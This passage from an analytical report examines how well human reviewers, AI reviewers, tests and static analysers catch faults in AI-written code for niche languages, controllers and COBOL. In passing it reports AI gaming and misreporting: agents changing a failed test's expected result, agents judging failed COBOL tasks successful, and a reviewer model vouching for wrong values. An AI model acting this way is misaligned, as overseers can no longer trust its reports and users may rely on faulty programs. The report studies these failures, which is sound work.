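The lack of reviewers who can read a niche language matters less if people often miss faults in Python or don't look for them. Suppose that 21 percent of changes get a written human comment, as at He and colleagues' company, and that each of those changes gets a careful review that finds half of its faults. Human review would then find about a tenth of all faults, and without it about 12 percent more would get through. GPT-4o failed about three times as often in Racket as in Python on hard matched problems, so on these assumptions the model's weakness in Racket matters much more than the lack of a reviewer.

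The calculation is crude and probably understates the value of reviewers. They may concentrate on the riskiest changes, and some who approve without comment have read the code. If careful review of every change caught half of the faults, losing the reviewers would double the number that got through. The estimate also leaves out the developer who runs the agent, who may read its code first. A team in which nobody knows the language loses that check as well.

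People who use niche languages may also be better reviewers than the average Python programmer, because someone who learns Haskell has often chosen to and may know several other languages. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it, and people who inherit an old system written in a niche language haven't chosen that language.

Long programming experience alone doesn't make someone a good reviewer. Tufano and colleagues found no significant link between years of programming and the chance of finding a planted fault. Their sample was small, but even at the upper end of the uncertainty range, ten more years of experience would raise detection only from 50 to about 57 percent. Expertise in a particular language may matter more, but the experiment couldn't measure its effect because all the participants worked in a language they knew.

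### Where more readers could come from

The number of people who know a language is hard to estimate. Counts of public repositories are only a crude guide, because one enthusiast can own dozens, while a COBOL programmer at a bank may have none.

When a team has more code to review, each reviewer's load depends on whether the team can find more reviewers. At He and colleagues' company, the number of reviewers rose by half, so each one's load doubled instead of tripling. The company's code is in Ruby, TypeScript, Python and Go, which many developers can read. If a team with two Racket programmers had the same increase in code and couldn't recruit a third, each would have three times as much to review. They might start approving changes without reading them, even though both are fluent in Racket.

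The team could also train a colleague. An AI assistant can explain unfamiliar code, but it can also remove the need to learn. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this with 52 developers who regularly used Python. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, an unfamiliar Python library for running several jobs at once. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors in it.

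The developers with the AI assistant averaged 50 percent on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67 percent, according to InfoQ (2026). The AI group wasn't significantly faster overall. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to resolve them on their own.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who had it write everything averaged 39 percent, while those who had it write the code and then asked questions until they understood it averaged 86 percent. These groups were very small, because the researchers divided 26 people among six patterns of use. People also chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may have scored well anyway.

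The trial shows that people learned less in one short session, not that experienced reviewers lose skills they already have. But a Python programmer who takes over a Racket project with an agent's help is also a learner, and the quiz covered much of what they would need to know to review the agent's code. If the agent writes every line and the programmer only approves it, the programmer may be in charge of the Racket code for years without learning to read it.

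Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" for AI companies, in which the people responsible for a piece of work explain it to an independent auditor without help from AI. If they can't, work on that part stops until they can. A small team could do something similar by having the programmer explain a sample of the Racket changes to an outside expert, which would take far less of the expert's time than reviewing every change. However, an auditor who doesn't know Racket could accept a fluent explanation that wrongly applies Python's rules to Racket.

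## Can AI reviewers, tests and static analysers replace the missing readers?

A team in which nobody reads Racket can still use AI reviewers, tests and static analysers, but these may also work less well in Racket than in Python. AI reviewers learned from the same scarce code as the model that wrote the program. Someone has to build a static analyser for each language. A model often chooses the inputs and expected answers for the tests.

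### AI reviewers in popular languages

More public code doesn't reliably make an AI reviewer more accurate. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities* (Shu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on functions from real projects in seven languages, using versions from before and after a security flaw was repaired. The models had to say whether each function was flawed. About half were, so guessing would score around 50 percent. The best model, a version of GPT-4o with extra training on this task, scored 81 percent in Go, its best language, and 66 percent in Python, its worst. Both languages had about 300 test functions, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

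Two other studies also found lower scores in Python. Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single Bugs*, had a language model plant security flaws in long files and asked other models to find the flaws. Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, tested newer, fairly cheap models on real flawed functions.

| Study and model | Measure | Python (%) | Comparison (%) |
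|---|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues, GPT-4o with extra training | functions judged correctly | 66 | Go: 81 |
| Pushkar and colleagues, Llama 3.3 | single planted flaws found | 51 | C: 94 |
| Pushkar and colleagues, GPT-4o mini | single planted flaws found | 55 | C: 90 |
| Lira and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 | real flaws found | 95 | C: 98 |
| Lira and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash | real flaws found | 95 | C: 99 |

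These results don't show that models understand Python worse than C, because the two languages tend to have different flaws. C programs can read or write outside their own memory, while Python flaws more often depend on what a program is supposed to do with its input. The model used to plant flaws may also have failed to plant some of the Python ones, which would have left nothing to find. Lira and colleagues showed their models only flawed functions, so a model that called everything flawed would have scored 100 percent.

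One result fits the idea that AI reviewers do worse in languages with less training data. Shu and colleagues' model was best at identifying the flawed lines in JavaScript, which had the most training examples in the study, and worst in C#, which had the fewest. But the C# score comes from only 13 functions.

All these languages have plenty of public code, so the studies can't show what happens in Racket. Other work on AI review covers similar languages. *Can LLMs Find Bugs in Code?* (2025) covers C, C++ and Python and leaves other languages to future work, and *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) covers Python and Java.

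### AI reviewers in a hardware language

The best evidence from a less common language is mostly encouraging. It comes from Verilog, which engineers use to design computer chips. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) contains 114 pairs of short Verilog modules, each a self-contained part of a circuit design. The modules in a pair share a specification, but one is correct and the other has an error that shows up only in simulation. Language models wrote 97 of the 114 faulty modules. Twelve models reviewed the modules one at a time, with the specification but without running anything.

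Eleven of the twelve missed at most 3.5 percent of the faulty modules. They differed much more in how often they rejected correct ones. The last column below is calculated from Mahmud's results, assuming that one module in ten is faulty.

| Reviewer | Faulty modules missed (%) | Correct modules rejected (%) | Share of warnings that would be false (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 14 |
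| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9 | 5.3 | 32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | 28.9 | 73 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8 | 58.8 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 | 26.3 | 41.2 | 83 |

Some of the false warnings came from mistakes about Verilog itself. Models misapplied its rules about how many bits a result has, or rejected legal features of its newer version, SystemVerilog. In other cases, models invented requirements that weren't in the specification. A poor grasp of a language can therefore make a reviewer too strict instead of too lenient. But scarce Verilog code may not be the cause, because *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) describes the same tendency to criticise correct code on widely used programming benchmarks.

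False warnings do more damage when nobody on the team can read the code. A Verilog engineer can dismiss one in a minute or two. A team without such an engineer has to ignore the reviewer, pay for outside help or let a coding agent change a module that may already be correct.

An AI reviewer can correctly flag faulty code but misidentify the fault. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both flagged a module whose reset was wrong, but they identified a legal piece of SystemVerilog as the fault and didn't mention the reset. Someone who trusted the explanation would have changed the wrong line. This was unusual, since 94 percent of the correct warnings identified the real fault. Of all the faulty modules, however, Llama 3.3 flagged 74 percent but correctly explained only 41 percent.

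Weaker reviewers became more accurate when they had to trace the circuit's behaviour before giving a verdict. Mahmud's standard prompt asked for a verdict and then a reason. Tracing first raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70 to 86 percent, but asking for the same careful trace after the verdict didn't help.

These miss rates are much lower than those in the Python test described earlier, where every model accepted at least 45 percent of the wrong patches. The Verilog modules, however, were at most 134 lines long and came with a full specification, while the Python patches changed a large framework, came with only a bug report and had already passed the project's tests. The size of the task and the clarity of the request probably matter more than the language, so the lower rates don't show that models review Verilog better than Python.

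There are also reasons to expect worse results elsewhere. Most of the Verilog designs came from a public benchmark whose correct solutions the reviewers may have seen in training. The models that wrote the faulty modules were from the Qwen family and none of the reviewers were, so the test didn't measure how well a model finds the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. Many languages are also rarer than Verilog, and a critic model did not improve results in the esoteric languages of *EsoLang-Bench*.

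Studies that plant faults in code probably overstate how well AI reviewers catch real ones. Mahmud could compare real model-written faults with artificial ones, such as a swapped operator, on 42 of the Verilog designs. The twelve reviewers together missed 5.6 percent of the real faults and 1.8 percent of the artificial ones.

### Rules that the code doesn't reveal

Mahmud's reviewers had a specification to compare the code with. Without one, a reviewer has to know or guess what the program should do. Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, tested this in three small experiments, each with five Python functions containing one planted bug. Every reviewer saw each function five times.

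In the first experiment, the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as getting leap years wrong at the turn of a century, and Claude found all of them every time. In the second, each bug broke a professional convention. Claude always noticed when an insurance calculation assumed that every year had 365 days, perhaps because the number 365 in a program is a familiar warning sign. But another function, which was tidy and would have been correct in another setting, used the wrong method to estimate an interest rate between two known ones, and Claude never noticed.

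The third experiment used four AI tools and more obscure rules. The table shows how many times out of five each tool found the bug.

| Rule that the function broke | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity billing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| When the gas industry's day begins | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Check digit in a ship's number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
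| Which medical code can be the main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fuel function had swapped the reserve times for the two kinds of aircraft. Claude stated in all five runs that the swapped times were official, so its review would have made a user more confident in a wrong program. No tool detected the medical error, which allowed a code for the external cause of an injury to be the main diagnosis.

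Small hints made a large difference. In an early version of the second experiment, the descriptions inside the functions stated the conventions, so Claude only had to compare the code with the description. Zietsman removed those statements and reran the test. In the third experiment, Amazon Q found the gas-day bug five times out of five until Zietsman deleted an unused line that hinted at it.

Executable specifications, which describe required behaviour in a form that a computer can run as tests, caught every bug. This was almost guaranteed, because their author knew where the bugs were. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what AI reviewers miss than of what a specification written without that knowledge would catch.

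All the functions were in Python, so the experiments don't show how the choice of language affects review. But a language's rules, like a medical convention, may not be visible in the code. The Lua condition "if stock" looks right to anyone who doesn't know that Lua treats zero as true. Lua tutorials explain this rule, so a strong model has probably learned it. The rules of a company's in-house language are more like the medical convention, because a model that has never seen the manual can't have learned them.

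### Tests in less familiar languages

Tests are a better defence against semantic carry-over than an AI reviewer that only reads the code, because running a test applies the language's actual rules. For example, a model might use "if stock" in Lua to check that an item is available, but Lua treats zero as true, so the shop would accept orders at zero stock. A test that the shop refuses those orders would fail, even if the same model wrote it.

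A test catches an error only if it covers the failing case and specifies the right result. Tests written by a model can leave out the case of zero stock, or specify the wrong total because the model misinterpreted which doses to add. An agent may also change a failed test's expected result to match the program. According to Zietsman, a 2025 study of test generation found that errors in tests written by language models were tightly clustered, while people's errors varied widely.

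Models also write tests less reliably in some languages than in others. In *Multi-SWT-Bench*, the test-writing benchmark mentioned earlier, Python was consistently above the average but was the best language in only four of the twelve combinations of agent and model, while TypeScript was the best in five. Go and C++ were below the average every time. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 82.5 percent of the Python bugs but only 50 percent of the Java ones, its worst result, although Java has almost as much public code as Python. Differences between the projects probably explain part of this.

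Many of the unsuccessful tests would have rejected a correct repair. Claude Opus 5 wrote at least one test that failed on the faulty program for 89 percent of the bugs, but its tests fully succeeded for only 65 percent. For the other 24 percent, something still failed after the developers' own repair. One agent's test for a Rust search tool checked for line numbers in the output but didn't switch on the option that displays them. In a C++ project, an agent's new tests worked but changed a combined report, so an existing test that compared the report with a saved copy failed.

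An agent can learn such habits from other public projects in the same language, but a niche language has few public projects. Agents therefore probably write worse tests in niche languages, and the Gleam and MoonBit tests that needed major repairs are consistent with this. *Multi-SWT-Bench* covers eight common languages, so it can't show how much worse the tests are.

### Static analysers need a builder for each language

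A static analyser doesn't depend on a language model's recall of Lua, but someone has to write the rules it applies. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the main tools work. CodeQL turns a program into a database and runs queries on it, for example to find untrusted input that reaches a sensitive command. Semgrep matches the structure of the code against patterns. Both rely on rules that experts write by hand, descriptions of what library functions do, and templates for each language.

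Some analysers handle only one language or a closely related pair. Li and colleagues used four traditional tools to study C, C++ and Java. CodeQL and Semgrep worked on all three languages, SpotBugs only on Java, and the Clang Static Analyzer only on C and C++. A company has less reason to build rules for a language with few users, so rarer languages probably have less coverage. An in-house language will have an analyser only if its owner pays for one.

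Losing these tools may not matter much, because they are far from reliable even in popular languages. Li and colleagues found that general coding agents detected more of 265 known security flaws than traditional analysers did. They also sampled 6,442 warnings that AI-based and traditional tools gave on active projects, and classed 5,896 as false alarms. Codex did most of this labelling, and people checked samples of it.

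Semantic carry-over may be a more promising target than security flaws because the same mistakes recur in many programs. Someone who knows Lua could write a rule that flags any attempt to read position 0 of a list, and every team could then use it. The condition "if stock" is harder to flag because Lua programs don't have to declare which values are numbers. The analyser would have to infer that "stock" is a number or else warn about many harmless conditions.

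### When several checks miss the same fault

Using several imperfect checks helps most when they miss different faults. Much of the benefit is lost when they miss the same fault for the same reason, which is called common-mode failure. The classic evidence is a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus describe and repeat in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Twenty-seven programmers at two universities worked separately from the same specification to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran the programs on a million random inputs. Programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if the programmers' mistakes had been unrelated, mostly because several programmers had made similar mistakes in geometry.

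Ron and colleagues gave the specification to coding agents using 23 models, each working in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 initial tests. Pascal, the least popular of the three languages today, succeeded least often, in 13 of 23 attempts compared with 18 for Python and 17 for Rust, though the difference could be due to chance. On a million further inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

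The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle through all three, which can be much larger. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle containing them has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13.

Switching languages didn't remove this mistake, because the agents got the geometry wrong whether they wrote in Python, Rust or Pascal. Of 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

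Carry-over errors should be different, because they come from the language. If an agent writes the dose program in both Lua and Python, the Lua version may return 15 where the Python version returns 35. The disagreement would reveal a fault without anyone reading either program. The comparison wouldn't help if the agent had misunderstood which doses to add, since both versions would give the same wrong total. These experiments didn't test the idea directly.

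Extra versions can still help when they share mistakes. When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller benefit on 224 contest problems in five popular languages. Majority votes among three programs achieved 43 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. The figure was 27 percent when one model wrote all three programs and 37 percent when all three were in the same language. Using different models therefore helped more than using different languages, but no combination beat the best single model.

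Asking the same model again helps even less. Mahmud had three models review each Verilog module five times, and the models gave the same verdict all five times for more than 90% of modules. Taking the majority verdict didn't improve accuracy.

It isn't clear whether better models will be more independent as reviewers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answers, as were models from the same developer. Nogueira and colleagues found that programs written by stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. Their study is closer to code review because it used programs, while the main analysis in the 2025 paper used multiple-choice questions. However, the models Nogueira and colleagues tested are older and smaller than the current best. On forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average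 correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The questions weren't about code, but the result suggests that models from different companies can share many errors.

### How many faults escape

An invented example shows how much shared mistakes can matter. Suppose that 10 percent of programs are wrong, and that an AI reviewer, a set of tests and a static analyser each check every program and each miss 30 percent of the wrong ones.

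If the misses are independent, the share of all programs that are wrong and pass every check is

0.10 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0027, or 0.27 percent.

If all three checks miss the same programs, the second and third add nothing, and the share is

0.10 × 0.3 = 0.03, or 3 percent.

Real checks probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose that a fifth of the wrong programs contain a fault that none of the checks can detect, perhaps because it breaks a rule that nobody wrote down. For the rest, the checks miss faults independently, at a rate of 12.5 percent each, so that each check still misses 30 percent overall. The share that escapes is then

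0.10 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³) = 0.0202, or about 2 percent.

| How the misses overlap | Wrong programs that escape, per 1,000 written |
|---|---|
| Independent | 2.7 |
| A fifth of wrong programs get past every check, the rest independent | 20 |
| Every check misses the same programs | 30 |

In the middle case, a fourth check with the same blind spot would catch almost no additional faults. A check that caught only half of the faults in that shared blind spot would cut the number that escape roughly in half. For a niche language, that check might be one test whose expected answer comes from a nurse or an engineer, or an hour of review by someone fluent in the language.

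The number of wrong programs that get through the checks depends on how many programs are written as well as the risk in each one. In another invented example, a firm produces 10,000 Python programs and 200 Racket programs in a year. Four percent of the Python programs are wrong and the checks together miss 10 percent of those, so 40 wrong programs get through. Twelve percent of the Racket programs are wrong and the checks miss 30 percent of those, so about 7 get through.

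| | Python | Racket |
|---|---|---|
| Programs written | 10,000 | 200 |
| Wrong programs | 400 | 24 |
| Wrong programs that escape | 40 | about 7 |
| Chance that a given program is wrong and escapes | 0.4% | 3.6% |

A Racket program is nine times as likely to contain an undetected fault, so a reviewer would find more faults per program by reading Racket code. But even a perfect review of all the Racket code would catch only 7 of the 47 faulty programs that would otherwise go undetected.

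## Which critical systems depend on languages that few people read?

Counting faults, as in the comparison of Python and Racket programs, gives a badly formatted report the same weight as a wrong valve setting. But some niche languages are used to control machinery or process payments, where a single fault can be dangerous or expensive. The best recent evidence on generated code in such languages comes from industrial control and COBOL, with a little from chip design.

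### Factory controllers

A programmable logic controller is a rugged computer that runs equipment such as pumps, conveyors and lifts. It works in cycles called scans. In each scan, it reads its sensors, runs its whole program and then sends the results to the motors and valves. A scan usually takes between 1 and 100 milliseconds, according to *ESBMC-GraphPLC* (2026), a paper on a tool for checking controller programs.

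An international standard, IEC 61131-3, defines the languages for these controllers. The most widely used is ladder diagram, which resembles an electrical circuit diagram and is familiar to automation engineers, so a factory may have plenty of people who can read its programs. However, the studies of generated code below use Structured Text, a text-based language similar to Pascal, which a technician who works with ladder diagrams every day may not be able to review. A Python programmer could follow most of the words but might know nothing about scans.

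### A loop that never sees the sensor

Suppose a valve has to stay open until a sensor reports that a tank is full. Someone used to Python might write this in Structured Text:

```
Valve := TRUE;
WHILE NOT TankFull DO
    Waiting := TRUE;
END_WHILE;
Valve := FALSE;
```

The program opens the valve, waits until the tank is full and closes the valve. On a typical controller, however, this happens:

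1. The controller copies the sensor readings into memory at the start of the scan. The tank isn't full, so TankFull is false.
2. The first line sets Valve to true, but only in memory. The controller sends its outputs at the end of the scan, so the real valve stays shut.
3. The loop keeps checking the stored copy of TankFull, which can't change until the next scan. The next scan can't begin until the loop ends.
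4. A watchdog timer, which the controller resets in every normal scan, runs out and halts the program.

Inputs don't refresh during a WHILE loop, so a change in a sensor can't end it, according to *WHILE Statement*, a manual page from the controller maker Rockwell Automation. Another Rockwell page, *WHILE_DO*, states that a loop that outlasts the watchdog timer causes a major fault, and suggests an IF statement instead. Some controllers do update their inputs in the middle of a scan. On those, a loop that waits for a tank to fill could end when the tank is full, but the program would still halt if filling took longer than the watchdog allows.

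A correct version needs only one line:

```
Valve := NOT TankFull;
```

If a scan takes 10 milliseconds and the tank takes a minute to fill, the controller runs this line about 6,000 times before the sensor's reading changes.

The loop looks right to a Python reader because an ordinary Python program runs once from top to bottom, so it needs a loop to wait. The loop's condition can also take a new sensor reading each time. A controller runs the whole program repeatedly, but the reader can't see that repetition in the code. The correct version may look wrong to a Python programmer because it seems to set the valve once and never check the tank again.

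The compiler is unlikely to catch an infinite loop. *Towards Comprehensively Understanding the Run-time Security of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2022) found that only three of the programming tools it studied checked for even a simple one before running the program. A loop that waits for a sensor reading to change is harder to detect, because the reading could in principle change and end the loop.

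However, even a basic test would catch this mistake, because it appears the first time the loop runs. It's more dangerous in a part of the program that rarely runs, such as alarm recovery.

### Controller programs that run but misbehave

Language models seem to make that mistake rarely, but they make many that are less obvious. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 301 Structured Text tasks. They ran each generated program and a correct one on the same inputs and compared the outputs after every scan. Across four ways of using the models, 84 percent of 9,632 attempts compiled and 72 percent behaved correctly. About one in seven of the programs that compiled (1,148 of 8,090) behaved incorrectly.

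Nearly all of these failures were silent. In 6,020 attempts by five of the models, about 750 programs ran to the end and gave wrong outputs. Only about two compiled but then failed to load or finish, the category that would include a loop that waits forever.

The risk grew with program length. The table covers the programs that the eight models wrote in a single attempt, grouped by the length of the correct version. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

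| Length of correct program (lines) | Compiled (%) | Behaved correctly (%) | Compiled programs that failed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 91 | 87 | 4 |
| 21–40 | 89 | 80 | 9 |
| 41–80 | 73 | 55 | 25 |
| More than 80 | 73 | 49 | 33 |

The longest group has only 27 tasks, and longer tasks are probably harder in other ways too. But real controller programs are often much longer than 80 lines, so the average of one in seven may be too optimistic for them.

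One failure involved a shift register, a row of stored values that all move one place when a signal arrives. The row held 1111 and the incoming value was 0, so the correct result was 0111. GPT-4o's program copied the 0 into the first place, then copied the first place into the second, and so on, which produced 0000. Two scans later, a reset cleared the row in both programs and their outputs matched again.

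Anyone who checked only the end of that test would have seen nothing wrong. Chen and colleagues closely examined 157 failures and found that comparing only the final outputs would have missed 98 of them. Some of these brief errors may be harmless, such as a lamp that turns on a hundredth of a second late, but a fast machine can respond to a wrong signal in that time.

The order of steps in the shift register mistake would also be wrong in Python, so the mistake isn't an example of semantic carry-over. A careful Python programmer might catch it. The same is probably true of the 22 percent of failures that involved arithmetic or boundary values. About a third of the failures involved timing, stored values or detecting the moment a signal changes. To find those, a reviewer has to work out which values the program keeps from one scan to the next.

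Chen and colleagues also built a system that generates five programs, repairs compile errors and chooses the one that does best on tests the model wrote. This raised the share of correct programs from 75 to 83 percent, but the number that compiled and failed rose slightly, from about 10 to 12 per 100 attempts, because more programs compiled.

### When the program moves equipment

A controller can issue the right commands in the right order and still damage something if the equipment responds slowly. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that closes a gripper, waits for a fixed time and raises a lift. If the gripper takes longer than usual to close, the lift rises without the object it was meant to carry. A safer program would wait for a sensor to confirm the grip.

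Researchers tested generated programs on 100 tasks in simulated plants, varying conditions such as how quickly devices responded. GPT-5.5 completed 84 percent of the easy cases but only 25 percent of the hard ones, in which several jobs share equipment. On hard tasks that involved moving machinery into position, its programs broke at least one safety rule in 65 percent of the cases that ran. Among other things, the rules prohibited certain movements and operating without a required interlock, a condition that must hold before a machine may move.

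GPT-5.5 had only one attempt and no tools in this test. Four systems that added checks and repairs didn't consistently improve its results. One of them generated a program that waited for confirmation that a receiver had taken an object before releasing it, but the receiver couldn't confirm until the object was released. The system also generated formal properties, which are precise conditions for a checker to verify, and these contained the same error. Because of this common-mode failure, the program passed its checks but could never finish the job.

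The simulation makes these failures more relevant than wrong outputs alone, but Kim and colleagues haven't compared their simulated equipment with measurements from real machines. The hard tasks for moving machinery have an average of 128 input and output signals.

Companies are already using agents for this work. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed at the appliance maker Midea and the robot maker KUKA. It reports that the agent cut development time on KUKA's internal projects by an average of 45 percent. In a separate test using GPT-5.5 on 65 tasks adapted from descriptions of industrial plants, every program compiled as part of its project, but the average score for behaviour was 65 out of 100. That score understates how well the programs worked, because outputs had to match the reference program's exactly and missing outputs received no credit.

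In one task, an oil refinery controller had to use a setting of 500 when flow was low and 2,500 when a measuring instrument failed. An early version of the agent's program compiled but used 2,500 in both cases. The agent found the error by simulating low flow and fixed it. A reviewer could have found it only by tracing both conditions to the block that sets the output.

Formal verification, which tries to prove that a program always satisfies a stated property, was less useful for programs with timers. In a separate check of 32 such programs, the tool neither proved nor disproved any of their 174 properties. Timers are common in industrial control, though other tools may handle them better.

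### COBOL in government and finance

COBOL programs process taxes, benefits, insurance claims and bank transactions. *Information Technology* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, lists the 11 old systems most in need of modernisation. Eight use outdated languages. The two Treasury systems on the list are 59 and 51 years old and run on COBOL and assembly language. Fewer and fewer people have the skills to support them. Dau and colleagues recruited only three COBOL professionals for their survey of developers, and attributed the difficulty to a shrinking community.

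COBOL programs can store the wrong number without reporting an error. Programmers must declare how many digits each numeric field can hold. If a program moves a payment of 1,250 into a three-digit field, COBOL normally drops the first digit and stores 250. Python's integers grow to fit their values, so Python programmers rarely need to check field sizes. The line that moves the payment looks correct because the field's size is declared elsewhere, sometimes hundreds of lines away.

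When Dau and colleagues gave GPT-4o 146 short COBOL problems, 42 percent of its programs compiled and 16 percent were correct. With the best version of their own COBOL-trained model, 74 percent compiled and 49 percent were correct. About 25 of every 100 programs from each model compiled but were incorrect. These made up 61 percent of GPT-4o's compiled programs and 33 percent of the trained model's.

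Those models are old and worked without tools. *Legacy-Bench* (Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes, 2026) tested coding agents on larger tasks in COBOL and other old languages. The best COBOL score was 35 percent, although the same models scored over 70 percent on a standard set of Python repairs. In one payroll task, an agent calculated a health deduction as $275 instead of $125, and its program still passed 24 of 29 hidden tests. In 97 percent of all failures, the agent judged its work successful.

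The three researchers work for Factory, a company that sells a coding agent. They conclude that COBOL itself is the obstacle, because 31 of the 44 tasks that no model solved were in COBOL. But the tasks differed between languages, and many of the COBOL ones required output in unusual number formats that had to match byte for byte, which would be difficult in any language.

Newer models do much better at translating COBOL into Java. Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026), the translation test mentioned earlier, uses ten COBOL programs and 30 in modern languages. It gives the average score for the modern languages and an overall score, in which COBOL counts for a quarter. The COBOL score should therefore be

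COBOL = 4 × overall − 3 × modern

| Model | Overall (%) | Modern languages (%) | COBOL to Java, estimated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.8 | 69.8 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.7 | 67.5 | 68 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.5 | 53.3 | 70 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.2 | 36.9 | 70 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.1 | 60.1 | 40 |

COBOL doesn't look like a particular weakness here, and GPT-5.5 did far better on it than on modern languages. Like GPT-5.5, many other models on the leaderboard scored almost exactly 70 percent, which would fit seven nearly perfect translations and three complete failures among the ten programs. If every model failed on the same three, those programs may have needed something that none could handle, or their tests may have been faulty. The score measures how well models read COBOL and write Java, not how well they write COBOL.

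Public tests may still make COBOL look easier than it is in practice, because programs typical of real mainframe systems are rarely public (*Spec2COBOLRot*, 2026). *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) used some private code, testing models with questions about an internal IBM collection. On long inputs, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered over 90 percent of questions correctly when it could choose from a list of answers, but only about half without the list. Removing the answer options lowered models' accuracy more in COBOL than in Python. An office asking a model to explain an old payment program would have no such options to give it. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

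### Chip design

Chip designers describe their designs mainly in Verilog and a similar language, VHDL, and software turns those descriptions into circuits. The people who read these languages are specialists, but a chip company usually employs many of them. Faults found late are very expensive, because nobody can change a circuit after it is manufactured.

There is little evidence on how well current models write these languages. In *Benchmarking Specialist Programming Languages*, a report by the AI company Cosine, success rates in Verilog were mostly between 20 and 30 percent. The best models tested included GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, which are no longer the strongest. The figures also don't separate designs that failed to compile from those that compiled but worked incorrectly.

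The shift register from the controller study shows how a general programmer could misjudge Verilog. The order of steps that failed in Structured Text works in Verilog with the assignment symbol <=, because the circuit reads all the old values before it changes any of them. With =, the same order fails as it did in the controller. The two versions differ by one character per line, and a Python programmer who didn't know the rule would probably reject the correct one.

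Chip companies run extensive simulations before manufacture, so a fault like this would have to go undetected in those simulations as well as in code review. AI reviewers also found nearly all the faults in Mahmud's short Verilog modules, though whole chips are far larger.

### What safety standards ask for

IEC 61508 is the main international standard for functional safety, which concerns control systems that protect people, such as one that stops a press when someone opens its guard. It defines four levels of safety and requires stronger evidence at each higher level. Many controller programs fall outside the standard because they only run a process and leave protection to a separate safety system.

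The 2010 edition requires a programming language that suits the application and makes mistakes easier to detect. Developers must follow a coding standard that rules out unsafe features and keeps the code understandable. Organisations must ensure that people are competent for their specific duties, which would be hard to show for a reviewer who can't read the language. Someone independent of the developers must assess the system's safety, with more independence required where the consequences are worse.

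The standard also classifies development tools by the harm they could do. The strictest class covers tools whose output can become part of the running program, such as compilers, and calls for evidence that they meet their specifications. The edition predates modern language models, but a model that writes controller code seems to fit this class. That evidence would be hard to provide, because a model has no precise specification of what it will write and may produce a different program each time.

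A company could instead treat the generated program as a draft and check it as thoroughly as one written by a person. The safety requirements apply to the finished system, including any code a model wrote. A company that follows the standard should therefore have people competent to read the code for its safety functions, whatever language it is written in. The ordinary control programs around those functions may get less attention.

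### Stricter testing and real incidents

Industrial companies often test a controller program on a simulated machine before connecting it to a real one, a practice called virtual commissioning. Kim and colleagues list commercial tools for this from Siemens and Mitsubishi Electric. Such a test would expose the waiting loop at once, but it would expose the early lift only if someone thought to simulate a slow gripper. For these programs, an engineer who knows how the equipment can misbehave may be more useful than another reader of Structured Text.

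Critical systems don't always get such care, however. Seven of the 11 federal systems on GAO's list had known security vulnerabilities, and only three had complete modernisation plans. An organisation that has put off known repairs for years may not test generated COBOL thoroughly either.

The failures described here happened in benchmarks, simulations or development, and none of these studies traces a real accident or financial loss to generated code. The studies are good evidence that models write faulty programs for these systems, but they do not measure how many faults get past engineers and tests and cause harm. Real cases could also be hard to identify. After an accident, investigators may trace a fault to a line of a controller program, but they would need records of whether a person or a model wrote it. A payroll office that corrects a wrong deduction may never look for the cause.

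## Can people check something easier to read than the code?

A payroll office with no COBOL programmer may still have people who can read Python or who know how much should be deducted from each employee's pay. Instead of the COBOL, they could check a program in a better-known language, the generator program that wrote the COBOL, a translation of the COBOL, or a specification with a proof. Each of these is shorter or easier to read than the COBOL, but each still requires people to trust something else.

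### Choosing a language that people can read

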